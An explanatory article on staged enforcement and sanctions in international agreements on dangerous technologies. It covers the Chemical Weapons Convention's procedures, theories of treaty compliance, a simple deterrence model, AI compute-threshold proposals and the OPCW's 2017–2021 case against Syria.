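# Sanctions and staged enforcement in international agreements on dangerous technologies

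## What is staged enforcement, and what steps does it consist of?

Staged enforcement is a fixed order of steps that the parties to an international agreement follow when one of them seems to have broken it. The steps begin with questions and inspections and end with penalties. The parties usually move to the next step only when the previous one has failed. Treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear materials and ozone-depleting substances all contain some version of it. One of the most detailed is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and bans the possession and use of chemical weapons.

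Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that negotiators discussing a nuclear test ban had worked on only half of the problem. Much of their discussion concerned how to detect secret tests. In *After Detection – What?*, Iklé (1961) pointed out that catching a violator achieves nothing unless the violator ends up worse off. A government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" has little reason to hold back, however good the inspectors are.

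A year earlier Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had sorted the possible reactions into four: world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures that restore the position it would have had without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. He had little faith in opinion ("one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short"). Restoration alone is also a weak deterrent, a problem Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". As Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, a cheat gains if nobody detects him and is merely back where he started if somebody does.

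Iklé's remedy was largely military and national. The injured country had to show that it would rearm and bear the cost. He did not foresee the specialised bodies that later treaties set up. Roberts's list of these includes the regular meetings under the Antarctic Treaty, the US–Soviet commission attached to the strategic arms agreements of 1972, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors. Such bodies partly answer Iklé by settling beforehand who has to do what, so that a response depends less on public anger, which fades. But they do not guarantee one. One US secretary of defense called the 1972 commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept", and Roberts, writing in 2001, found few cases in which compliance had returned without a change of regime.

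### The sequence

The general sequence has eight steps. Somebody raises a concern, and the suspected state gets a chance to clarify. If doubts remain, a fact-finding body establishes what happened. The competent body then makes a finding of non-compliance and sends the state a request with a deadline. If the state misses the deadline, the parties suspend some of its rights, and they refer grave cases to the United Nations. Once the state has corrected the violation, the parties restore its rights. Few treaties specify all eight steps, and the order is looser in practice than on paper, as the chemical weapons rules show.

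Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows any party that doubts another's compliance to ask it directly for an explanation. The other party must reply within ten days and show how the information it provides resolves the doubt. The complaining state can also go through the Executive Council, a body of 41 elected member states, which has 24 hours to pass the question on. The suspected state then has ten days to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the answer back. If the answer is inadequate, the complaining state can ask the Council to obtain a better one, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the evidence. The next step is a special session of the Council. If the concern is still unresolved after 60 days, the complaining state can request a special session of all the parties, and it can do so sooner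 if it thinks the matter is urgent. A government can therefore delay the process by about two months by giving prompt but inadequate answers, unless its accuser chooses a faster route.

The faster route is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Council's members (31 of 41) vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the requesting party nor the inspected state takes part in the vote. Deadlock, which prevents action in most international bodies, therefore lets the inspection proceed. The state may still shield sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty, but the inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they got, including any obstruction.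 Their task is to establish facts, and fact-finding bodies do not always have a mandate for attribution, a finding of who was responsible.

*The Compliance Provisions*, a legal study of the Convention, notes that the text does not directly specify who declares that a state has broken the treaty. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who spent 13 years in the OPCW's secretariat, reports that the negotiators disagreed, with some holding that each state should judge for itself and others expecting the Council to do it. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. The Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, whereas the Conference, where all parties sit, has to seek consensus first. He reasons that this difference makes sense only if the Council has to settle urgent cases.

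The Council can skip the declaration, which makes the gap matter less. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows it to ask a state to "redress the situation within a specified time" while it is still considering "doubts or concerns". Because the Council does not have to find the state guilty first, the request is easier for governments to vote for and for the state to obey. The treaty does not fix the length of the deadline. When the Council used this power on Syria, it allowed 90 days, as HSToday reported.

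Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out the penalties. If the state misses the deadline, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges under the Convention. This is suspension of rights in the strict sense, because the state loses only benefits that the agreement itself grants. In various treaties, these benefits include votes, trade and technical assistance. Where a prohibited activity may seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may also recommend collective measures, and each government decides whether to act on the recommendation.

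Referral to the United Nations is the only compulsory step in Article XII. The Conference "shall" bring cases "of particular gravity" to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Executive Council has the same duty when a case is both grave and urgent, and it need not wait for a deadline to expire or for the Conference to meet. Referral is therefore only loosely the last step, since a serious enough violation can reach the United Nations almost at once.

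Under the single clause on restoration, suspension lasts until the state "undertakes the necessary action to conform with its obligations". The wording leaves room for dispute because a state can undertake an action long before finishing it, and Article XII contains no test for when a state has done enough.

Governments have used the informal versions of these steps far more readily than the formal ones. According to Trapp and Tang's *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021), none of the treaty's 193 parties had yet asked the Council for formal clarification or requested a challenge inspection. Either request is an open accusation, and Trapp and Tang suspect that governments considered this too politically damaging. Some governments may also have worried about the implied link to sanctions.

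When the two largest holders of chemical weapons were about to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles, diplomats briefly considered using Article XII but decided that would be unwise. The Conference instead adopted a decision that set out the remaining steps, time frames and regular progress reports, and avoided the word "non-compliant". A legal article, *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017), calls this an informal non-compliance procedure. Trapp and Tang see this arrangement and a 2003 plan to help states pass the national laws the treaty requires both as evidence that the cooperative approach works when a state lacks capacity, expertise or money. Neither case involved a government that had decided to cheat, so they are weak evidence about the situation that worried Iklé.

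### The four actors

Most staged systems divide the work among a technical secretariat, a small council, a conference of all parties and, outside the treaty, the UN Security Council. The bodies' names vary by treaty, and some secretariats have no inspectors. The limits below are those of the chemical weapons regime, except that the Security Council's powers come from the UN Charter.

| Actor | What it can do | What it cannot do |
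|---|---|---|
| Technical secretariat and inspectors | Check declarations, inspect sites, report facts, offer technical help | Make the formal finding of non-compliance, impose penalties, act as a court |
| Executive council | Seek clarification, review inspection reports, set deadlines, recommend penalties, refer grave and urgent cases | Suspend a state's rights on its own authority |
| Conference of all parties | Suspend rights, recommend collective measures, refer grave cases | Compel members to join collective measures, authorise force |
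| UN Security Council | Impose binding sanctions, authorise force | Adopt such measures over the veto of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States |

Independence from governments is the important difference between the secretariat and the other three. Inspectors may not take instructions from any government, and their value depends on whether states that distrust one another can believe them. The members of the council and the conference are governments, which vote according to their interests. Trapp describes the determination of compliance as a political process that the drafters assumed would rest on evidence. He also notes that the final step, referral to the Security Council, is weak because a veto may prevent further action.

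### The law where a treaty has no such steps

If a treaty does not address violations, general international law offers its parties two remedies. The first is in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties operate. It applies to a material breach, which is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one allows the other to suspend or end it. If it has more, the others may do so "by unanimous agreement", in the text reprinted by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments. Without such agreement, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's breach radically changes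 every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. Article 65 requires written notice and, except in special urgency, at least three months for objections.

The second remedy is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state tries to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, for instance by withholding something it owes under a different treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate, but it may take urgent steps to protect its rights in the meantime. Countermeasures must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and must stop once the wrongdoer complies. The Commission did not settle how far states that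 are not injured may use them.

These remedies fit a trade agreement better than a ban on a weapon. A state that suspends a disarmament treaty in response to a breach frees itself to build the weapon, which it may not want to do. Roberts observes that the United States was not going to respond to Russian violations of the biological weapons ban by rebuilding an arsenal it gave up in 1969. The default law also leaves each government to judge the evidence of a breach, and governments do not readily accept one another's evidence. Many American allies came to distrust US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to substantiate its "Yellow Rain" allegations of Soviet-backed chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. A violation may also threaten hardly anyone outside its own region. Roberts writes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty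 showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

States add special procedures to avoid these difficulties. Inspectors who answer to no single government supply the facts, decisions need a two-thirds vote rather than unanimity, and the violator loses privileges while the prohibition continues to bind everyone. The procedure also gives a state that has fallen behind through incompetence a chance to comply before anyone calls it a violator. The Vienna Convention and the Commission's articles both allow such treaty-specific rules. Individual governments also keep their own tools, including economic sanctions and criminal prosecutions, which Trapp and Tang treat as a parallel track of enforcement.

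### Frontier AI training and compute thresholds

Frontier AI training is the computation that produces the most capable AI models. A developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. A training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic, and the total depends on the hardware and how long it runs. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an agreement forbids or monitors a run, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover this example and one of 10²⁷ would not. Thresholds appeal to treaty drafters because large runs need large, visible stocks of hardware. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI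 isn't impossible*, an opinion article by researchers who argue that a global pause is feasible, estimates that going well beyond current frontier models would require hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, but concedes that a small run on one computer may be impossible to detect. However, FLOP doesn't measure a model's ability. As training methods improve, the same computation yields a more capable model, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models to be trained below it.

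As of late 2026, no treaty that limits frontier AI training is in force, and there are only proposals. After leaders at the UN General Assembly called in September for pacing and coordination, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and asked for practical solutions. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary published at the end of October, reports that more than 30 political leaders support a call for an international AI agency. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has suggested limits in the form of common industry standards, with thresholds based on a model's measured capability instead of its training computation. Some campaigners have drafted treaty clauses. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute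 Resolution* adopts the clarification procedure from the chemical weapons rules but cuts the time for a reply from ten days to five, on the ground that digital developments spread quickly.

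## When does the prospect of a penalty keep a state in compliance?

Under staged enforcement, weeks or months of questions and requests usually come before any penalty. Whether waiting makes sense depends on why states break their agreements. A government that has misread a treaty or lacks the staff to carry it out needs an explanation or practical help, while one that is cheating on purpose gains from every month of delay. Since the early 1990s, scholars of international relations have disagreed about how common deliberate cheating is and how well penalties prevent it.

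### The case for help and persuasion

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom break a treaty as a calculated choice. They assume that states tend to comply, and they give three reasons. Following an existing rule takes less effort than deciding each time whether to obey it. A treaty also at least partly reflects a state's own interests, because its officials helped negotiate it. And governments, like people, mostly accept that the law binds them.

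Most apparent breaches, in their view, come from ambiguity, incapacity or delay. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that was the periphery. (Some observers suspected that Moscow was testing how much Washington would tolerate, so ambiguity is not always innocent.)

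Incapacity matters most when a treaty requires a government to change what other people do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent is harder because the government has to regulate power stations and drivers, which requires laws, inspectors and money. Rich states also fail to control what their companies do. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where export controls were presumably among the strongest. Delays also occur because large economic changes take years, so a check at any one moment may make a state look worse than it is.

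If these are the usual causes, the remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, more openness about what each state is doing, and technical and financial help. The best-known example of such help is the ozone treaty's assistance to developing countries. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect. They also argue that a treaty can survive a fair amount of rule-breaking within bounds, much as American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit.

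*The New Sovereignty* (Chayes and Chayes, 1995) develops a "managerial" model of compliance, in which the parties keep discussing what the rules mean and how to apply them. In this model, the main pressure on a state is its need to remain a member in good standing of the organisations through which governments run their common affairs.

This kind of persuasion can be uncomfortable for the suspected state, which has to give reasons for its conduct and have other governments examine them. As its excuses fail, it must eventually either comply or openly defy the rule. Chayes and Chayes give the example of a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing inland. For years the Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the ABM Treaty allowed. It eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

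However, the United States had also linked the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, so the Soviet Union stood to lose that progress as well as the argument. In another case, Japan joined a moratorium on whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. It is hard to tell from such examples how much persuasion alone would have achieved.

Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can verify the general level of compliance statistically, and that they chose their starting assumption because it was useful. Their cases show that innocent breaches exist, and they argue plausibly that these are common. But they leave room for coercion "in egregious cases", and secretly building a banned weapon would surely be one.

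### The reply: most treaties ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply and that enforcement is rare, but deny that its rarity shows it is unnecessary. They give the analogy of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a rival district that made no cuts, finds about the same number in both, and decides that rehearsals were a waste of money. But her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break.

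Downs and colleagues define depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many arms treaties were shallow. The interim agreement from the first US–Soviet strategic arms talks froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing numbers. The second treaty, SALT II, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. High compliance with such agreements is little evidence of whether states would comply with a treaty that required real sacrifices.

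A simple model shows why the depth of an agreement should matter. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if they had no agreement. Both do better with lower tariffs, but each does better still in the short run if it cheats while the other complies. The victim can respond by returning to high tariffs for a time. In the model, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about what governments value, but the finding that deeper agreements need stronger punishment is more general. Downs and colleagues argue that the penalty also has to match the cheat's gain rather than the victim's loss,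 because deterrence must take priority over fairness and justice.

The history of trade agreements fits the prediction that enforcement becomes stronger as commitments become deeper. Under earlier world trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling against it. When governments agreed to open their markets further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, under which rulings take effect unless every member votes to reject them. However, governments that trust each other enough to make deep commitments may also be the ones most willing to accept binding rulings.

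They also give examples of plain cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, limited the size of warships, and they consider it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced. The vagueness of parts of the treaty doesn't explain these oversized ships, and financial help wouldn't have solved the problem.

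Both sides cite the rules against oil pollution by tankers in support of their view. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 governments adopted a different rule, requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance with it has been almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to how easily shipping authorities can check whether a ship has the right tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Both explanations are probably right, since port authorities have to find the fault before they can detain the ship. But the offenders were private companies whose ships were already in a foreign harbour, and governments rarely have that much leverage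 over one another.

The treaties that cut nuclear missiles and conventional forces in Europe around 1990 were deep and had no formal penalties, which also fits poorly with the argument of Downs and colleagues. They discount these treaties because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing, which is reasonable but also convenient for their argument. Formal penalties may be the wrong thing to look for, however. Dai, a political scientist, reads their work as showing that some US–Soviet agreements held partly because each side expected to be punished for any dramatic violation, even though the texts provided for no punishment. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

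The two positions are closer than they first appear, because help and persuasion suit a state that intends to comply, while penalties matter when a treaty requires a state to give up something it badly wants. A ban on a militarily useful technology would require rival states to give up a great deal, so the good compliance record of undemanding treaties is a poor guide to how such a ban would fare.

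### Why penalties might rise by steps

The best-known evidence that penalties should start small comes from villages. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that share pastures, forests and irrigation water without destroying them. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) drew on long-lived cases such as Swiss mountain meadows, Japanese village lands and Spanish irrigation systems, and proposed eight principles that they had in common. One is graduated sanctions, penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

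This principle puzzled Ostrom, as she recalled in a chapter of Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*. She had spent 15 years studying the police and knew the economic theory of crime, according to which the expected penalty has to exceed the profit from the offence. In many of the villages, the first penalty was far too small for that. She came to think of it as a way to inform people. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and so do the neighbours, who are willing to follow the rules as long as most other people do. The offender can also see from the small fine that the community still trusts him and regards the offence as a mishap. If the offence were ignored, more people could start breaking the rules.

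The same chapter reports that Michael Cox coded 33 studies that tested Ostrom's principles, and that 73 percent of them were moderately or highly supportive. That figure is for the principles as a set, so it doesn't show that graduated sanctions in particular improved outcomes.

Historical records are less encouraging. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) examined the written rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England and found that graduated sanctions were rare. The ratio of graduated sanctions was 0.07 in the Dutch commons, 0.01 in the Spanish and zero in the English. One textbook example came from the Dutch common of Exel, which in 1621 fined anyone who kept too many sheep six stuivers a head for the first offence, double for the second, and an amount still to be decided for the third. Many rules carried no penalty, especially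 where the users wrote the rules themselves. De Moor and colleagues could count only formal penalties, since archives don't record informal ones such as a scolding from the neighbours. Their results still suggest that a commons can last for centuries without formal graduated fines.

In a computer model by Zosh et al., a planner sets fines for simulated users of a shared resource. The planner arrives at graduated sanctions only under particular assumptions about how the users learn. When it can redistribute the money from the fines, it sets very harsh penalties instead.

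The study of business regulation separately produced a similar idea, the enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and, if the firm does not respond, moves up to a warning letter, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspension or revocation of the firm's licence. The pyramid narrows because most cases should end at the base. Punishing at once antagonises firms that would have cooperated, and relying only on persuasion encourages others to take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works because firms know about the severe penalties at the top. They drew on studies of regulators in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes, and on the game theory of repeated dealings, in which a good strategy is to cooperate first and retaliate only if the other side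 cheats.

This evidence may not apply to rival states. Villagers can see one another's sheep, and one extra sheep does little damage, so the community risks almost nothing by responding mildly at first. A hidden weapons programme, however, may do most of its damage before anyone finds it. The villager also has to go on living among the people who fined him, whereas a powerful state may depend very little on its accusers. Finally, the pyramid needs a credible threat of a severe penalty at the top. A regulator can close a nursing home, but no authority can close a state, and a veto can stop the Security Council from imposing any penalty on one.

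Staged enforcement still has one advantage in international politics, which is that it helps to separate honest states from dishonest ones. A state that does not comply after receiving an explanation, an offer of help and a reasonable deadline has few excuses left, so other governments can agree on a penalty more easily. But each stage also gives a deliberate violator more time.

### A simple deterrence condition

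A short inequality shows how much the time matters. Suppose that cheating brings a state a gain of g each month and that D months pass before the penalty arrives. Let S be the size of the penalty and p the chance that the other parties both detect the violation and punish it. The last ingredient is δ (delta), the monthly discount factor, which is the weight that a government gives to something a month away compared with the same thing today. The penalty deters if

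g × D < p × δ^D × S

The prospect of a penalty keeps a state in compliance when the expected loss from the penalty exceeds what the state would gain by cheating before the penalty arrives. The expected loss is the government's own estimate at the time it decides whether to cheat.

The example below uses the invented values g = 2, p = 0.5, δ = 0.98 and S = 60, so the full penalty equals 30 months of gains.

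| Delay before the penalty | Gain from cheating | Expected cost of the penalty | Does it deter? | Penalty that would just deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 26.6 | Yes | 27 |
| 12 months | 24 | 23.5 | No, narrowly | 61 |
| 49 months | 98 | 11.1 | No | 527 |

The gain from violating overtakes the expected penalty just before the twelfth month. After 49 months, the penalty would have to be almost nine times as large to deter. Making it certain would not help much, because a certain penalty of 60, discounted for the delay, would be equivalent to only about 22, against a gain of 98. Deterrence weakens mainly because the gain grows, not because the government is impatient. If the government cared about the future as much as the present (δ = 1), the break-even point would move only from about 12 months to 15.

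The probability p also combines two chances, that inspectors detect a violation and that governments act on it. Suppose that inspectors detect 90 percent of violations but governments act on only a fifth of those cases. Then p is 0.18 and the expected cost after six months is 9.6, so cheating is worthwhile for a state that gains 12 from it. This example illustrates Iklé's point that detection alone does not deter violations.

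The condition discounts the penalty but not the gains, so it slightly understates deterrence. Discounting both would move the break-even point to about 13 months. A larger error overstates deterrence, because the left side assumes that the gains always stop after D months, while a violator who is never detected keeps gaining. If an undetected violation lasts five years, the expected gain in the six-month case rises from 12 to 66 (half of 12 plus half of 120), well above the expected cost of 26.6. The penalty in that case would deter only if undetected violations also ended within about 20 months. The condition also treats the monthly gain as constant and the penalty as a single immediate loss, but real sanctions may take effect slowly and weaken over time.

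### What the condition leaves out

The inequality applies to a government deciding whether to cheat, not to honest mistakes. A state that misses a target because it has no inspectors will miss it whatever the value of S, and a fine may take away money it needed to hire some. Heavy penalties may also discourage states from reporting their own failures. If the experts can be wrong, compliant states risk punishment too. Deterrence depends on how much cheating raises a state's chance of being penalized, so careless accusations weaken it even when the penalties are severe.

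The condition also wrongly treats p and S as independent, when punishing a state also harms the states that punish it. Countries that impose a trade embargo lose exports, so they may prefer not to impose one. A threat to double the penalty from 60 to 120 would weaken deterrence if it reduced the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 0.2. Chayes and Chayes are right about this difficulty, which is serious for anyone who wants to solve the problem with bigger threats. Downs and colleagues identify another motive for restraint in trade policy. Political leaders expect to face domestic pressure to break the rules themselves one day, so they agree on penalties that are high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to accept when they need to cheat.

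The most serious omission, for dangerous technologies, is the gain that no penalty can reverse. A government can lower a tariff, but a state that has learned how to build a weapon keeps the knowledge after sanctions begin. If the violator in the example completes its project in the ninth month, and the result is worth a further 100 to it, a six-month process might stop the project in time. With a twelve-month process, the state can expect to lose 23.5 and gain 124. Even if it later gives in to sanctions, it may already have used the weapon or passed the designs to someone else. In such cases a treaty may need an interim measure, a temporary restriction that applies before the experts have fully established the facts. Some of these restrictions will fall on states that have done nothing wrong.

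## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention's steps work against Syria?

The 49-month delay in the deterrence example comes from Syria's case. In March 2017, three chemical attacks hit the Syrian town of Ltamenah, and OPCW investigators later attributed them to the Syrian air force. The other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021. No member had been sanctioned this way before, according to AP (2026), so Syria is the only full test of the Convention's formal steps.

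Syria joined the convention reluctantly in September 2013, under Western pressure, weeks after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a report by the OPCW's director-general, recounts that other countries destroyed the chemicals that left Syria in 2014. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities in Syria's declaration, the list of weapons and sites that a new member has to submit. But they could never confirm that the declaration was complete.

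### What must come before a suspension

The parties to the Convention cannot suspend a state's rights straight away. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, quotes Article VIII, paragraph 36, which requires the Council to consult the suspected state and, where appropriate, set it a deadline. If the Council thinks more is necessary, it can inform all the parties, take the matter to the Conference or recommend measures. Under Article XII, paragraph 2, the Conference can suspend rights only if the state misses that deadline. A state that attacks a town with sarin therefore gets a deadline before it loses its vote, just as a state with incomplete paperwork does.

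The other steps do not depend on a missed deadline. Formal clarification under Article IX is optional. In Syria's case, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat asked most of the questions, because Article VIII, paragraph 40, requires it to tell the Council about any doubt that it cannot resolve with the state concerned. Collective measures (Article XII, paragraph 3) and referral to the United Nations (paragraph 4) depend on how serious the violation is, so the parties could have taken either step as soon as they accepted that Syria had used sarin.

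### From the attacks to the suspension

Insurgents began an offensive towards the city of Hama on 21 March 2017. In OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the Conference repeated the investigators' findings on three chemical attacks that followed at Ltamenah, north of the city. On 24 March a Syrian Su-22 aircraft dropped a sarin bomb that affected at least 16 people. The next day a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of the hospital, affecting at least 30. A second sarin bomb, on 30 March, affected at least 60. On 4 April sarin reportedly killed around 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town nearby.

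The OPCW already had a Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, which its director-general had formed in 2014. The Mission had a mandate to determine whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but not to identify who. On 2 November 2017 and 13 June 2018, it reported on the Ltamenah attacks.

In 2015 the Security Council had created a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the United Nations, to identify who was responsible for attacks. By late 2016 the Mechanism had found Syrian forces responsible for three. It graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and on 26 October 2017 it reported sufficient evidence that Syria was responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack. Russia, Syria's ally, responded by vetoing a further extension of the Mechanism's mandate in the Security Council. The Mechanism closed in November, the same month the Fact-Finding Mission issued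 its first report on Ltamenah, which left the OPCW without a joint body to identify who was responsible there.

The other governments took about seven months to replace the Mechanism. France launched a partnership of states against impunity for chemical attacks in January 2018, and its members pressed for a special session of the Conference. On 27 June 2018 the Conference, where Russia has no veto, instructed the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat could do this only for incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use, and on which the Mechanism had not already reported. The Trench points out that this excluded the Ghouta attack of 2013, which happened before the Mission existed.

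The Investigation and Identification Team, which exercised this power, did not begin work until June 2019. It chose nine of 33 possible incidents to investigate and published its first report, on Ltamenah, on 8 April 2020. Its most persuasive evidence was that by-products in the sarin matched those expected from Syria's production method. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* adds that they also matched samples OPCW laboratories had kept from Syria's declared stockpile. The team identified the air force units and bases involved but could not establish who gave the orders.

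The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible, meaning that the evidence would persuade an ordinarily prudent person. The phrase comes from the International Criminal Court's rules on arrest warrants, and a conviction would require stronger evidence. The standard seems reasonable for a penalty that the parties can later reverse, such as the loss of a vote.

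On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things: declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue with its original declaration. The vote was 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, one more than the 28 votes needed for two thirds of the Council's 41 members. AFP reported that Russia, China and Iran voted against.

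The Council also decided in advance what would happen if Syria did nothing. The director-general was to report within 100 days, and if he reported that Syria had not complied, the Council's recommendation to act under Article XII would go to the next session of the Conference. The request's supporters therefore did not have to assemble their narrow majority again after Syria and its allies had had three months to lobby wavering members.

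The director-general, Fernando Arias, wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister on 20 July 2020 to explain the obligations and offer help. He had received no answer by 14 October, when he reported in the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) that Syria had completed none of the three measures. The Conference was due to meet from 30 November, but it did not vote until the second part of its session, in April 2021. After talks on a consensus text failed, it suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

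| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Days since last attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last attack at Ltamenah | 30 March 2017 | – | 0 |
| Second fact-finding report | 13 June 2018 | 440 | 440 |
| Conference creates the power of attribution | 27 June 2018 | 14 | 454 |
| Attribution report | 8 April 2020 | 651 | 1,105 |
| Request with a 90-day deadline | 9 July 2020 | 92 | 1,197 |
| Report of failure | 14 October 2020 | 97 | 1,294 |
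| Suspension of rights | 21 April 2021 | 189 | 1,483 |

About three quarters of the time passed before the OPCW formally named anyone. The treaty's own steps took 378 days, and 281 of those were spent waiting for governments to meet and vote. The deadline accounted for only 90 days, though it looks like the slow part on paper.

Much of the early delay came from the loss of the Joint Investigative Mechanism. The mechanism took 205 days to attribute the Khan Shaykhun attack, which happened within a week of the last attack at Ltamenah. If someone had attributed the Ltamenah attacks as quickly, and the later steps had taken the same time as they did, the suspension would have come after about 19 months instead of 49. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the Khan Shaykhun attack killed far more people and drew more attention. Even so, the largest delay in the table was the wait for the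 new team's report, and more than half of that wait was the year that passed before the team began work.

### What Syria lost and what it still owed

The Conference took away Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body or its subsidiary organs. Syria remained a member, and Fadel Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that it could still attend meetings and submit documents. The decision did not affect trade or technical assistance.

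The Conference suspended the rights "without prejudice" to Syria's obligations, so Syria still had to declare and destroy its weapons, admit inspectors and refrain from chemical attacks. The penalty was very small. Syria lost its vote, one of 193, and the chance of a seat on a 41-member council.

The parties could have gone further. The Conference did not recommend collective measures, and its decision does not cite the Convention's paragraphs on collective measures or referral. It did send the decision to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and the UN Secretary-General had already passed on the Executive Council's 90-day request in July 2020. But Syria's case had been before the Security Council since 2013, and its members no longer agreed on it. A more formal referral would have met the same veto that ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism.

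### Syria's and Russia's objections

Syria denied ever using chemical weapons. Syria and Russia objected to the vote, the evidence and the investigators' right to attribute attacks at all. The fullest account of their objections is the record of a Security Council debate in May 2021, the United Nations' *Syria Must Declare All Chemical Warfare Agents Produced at Former Production Facility*.

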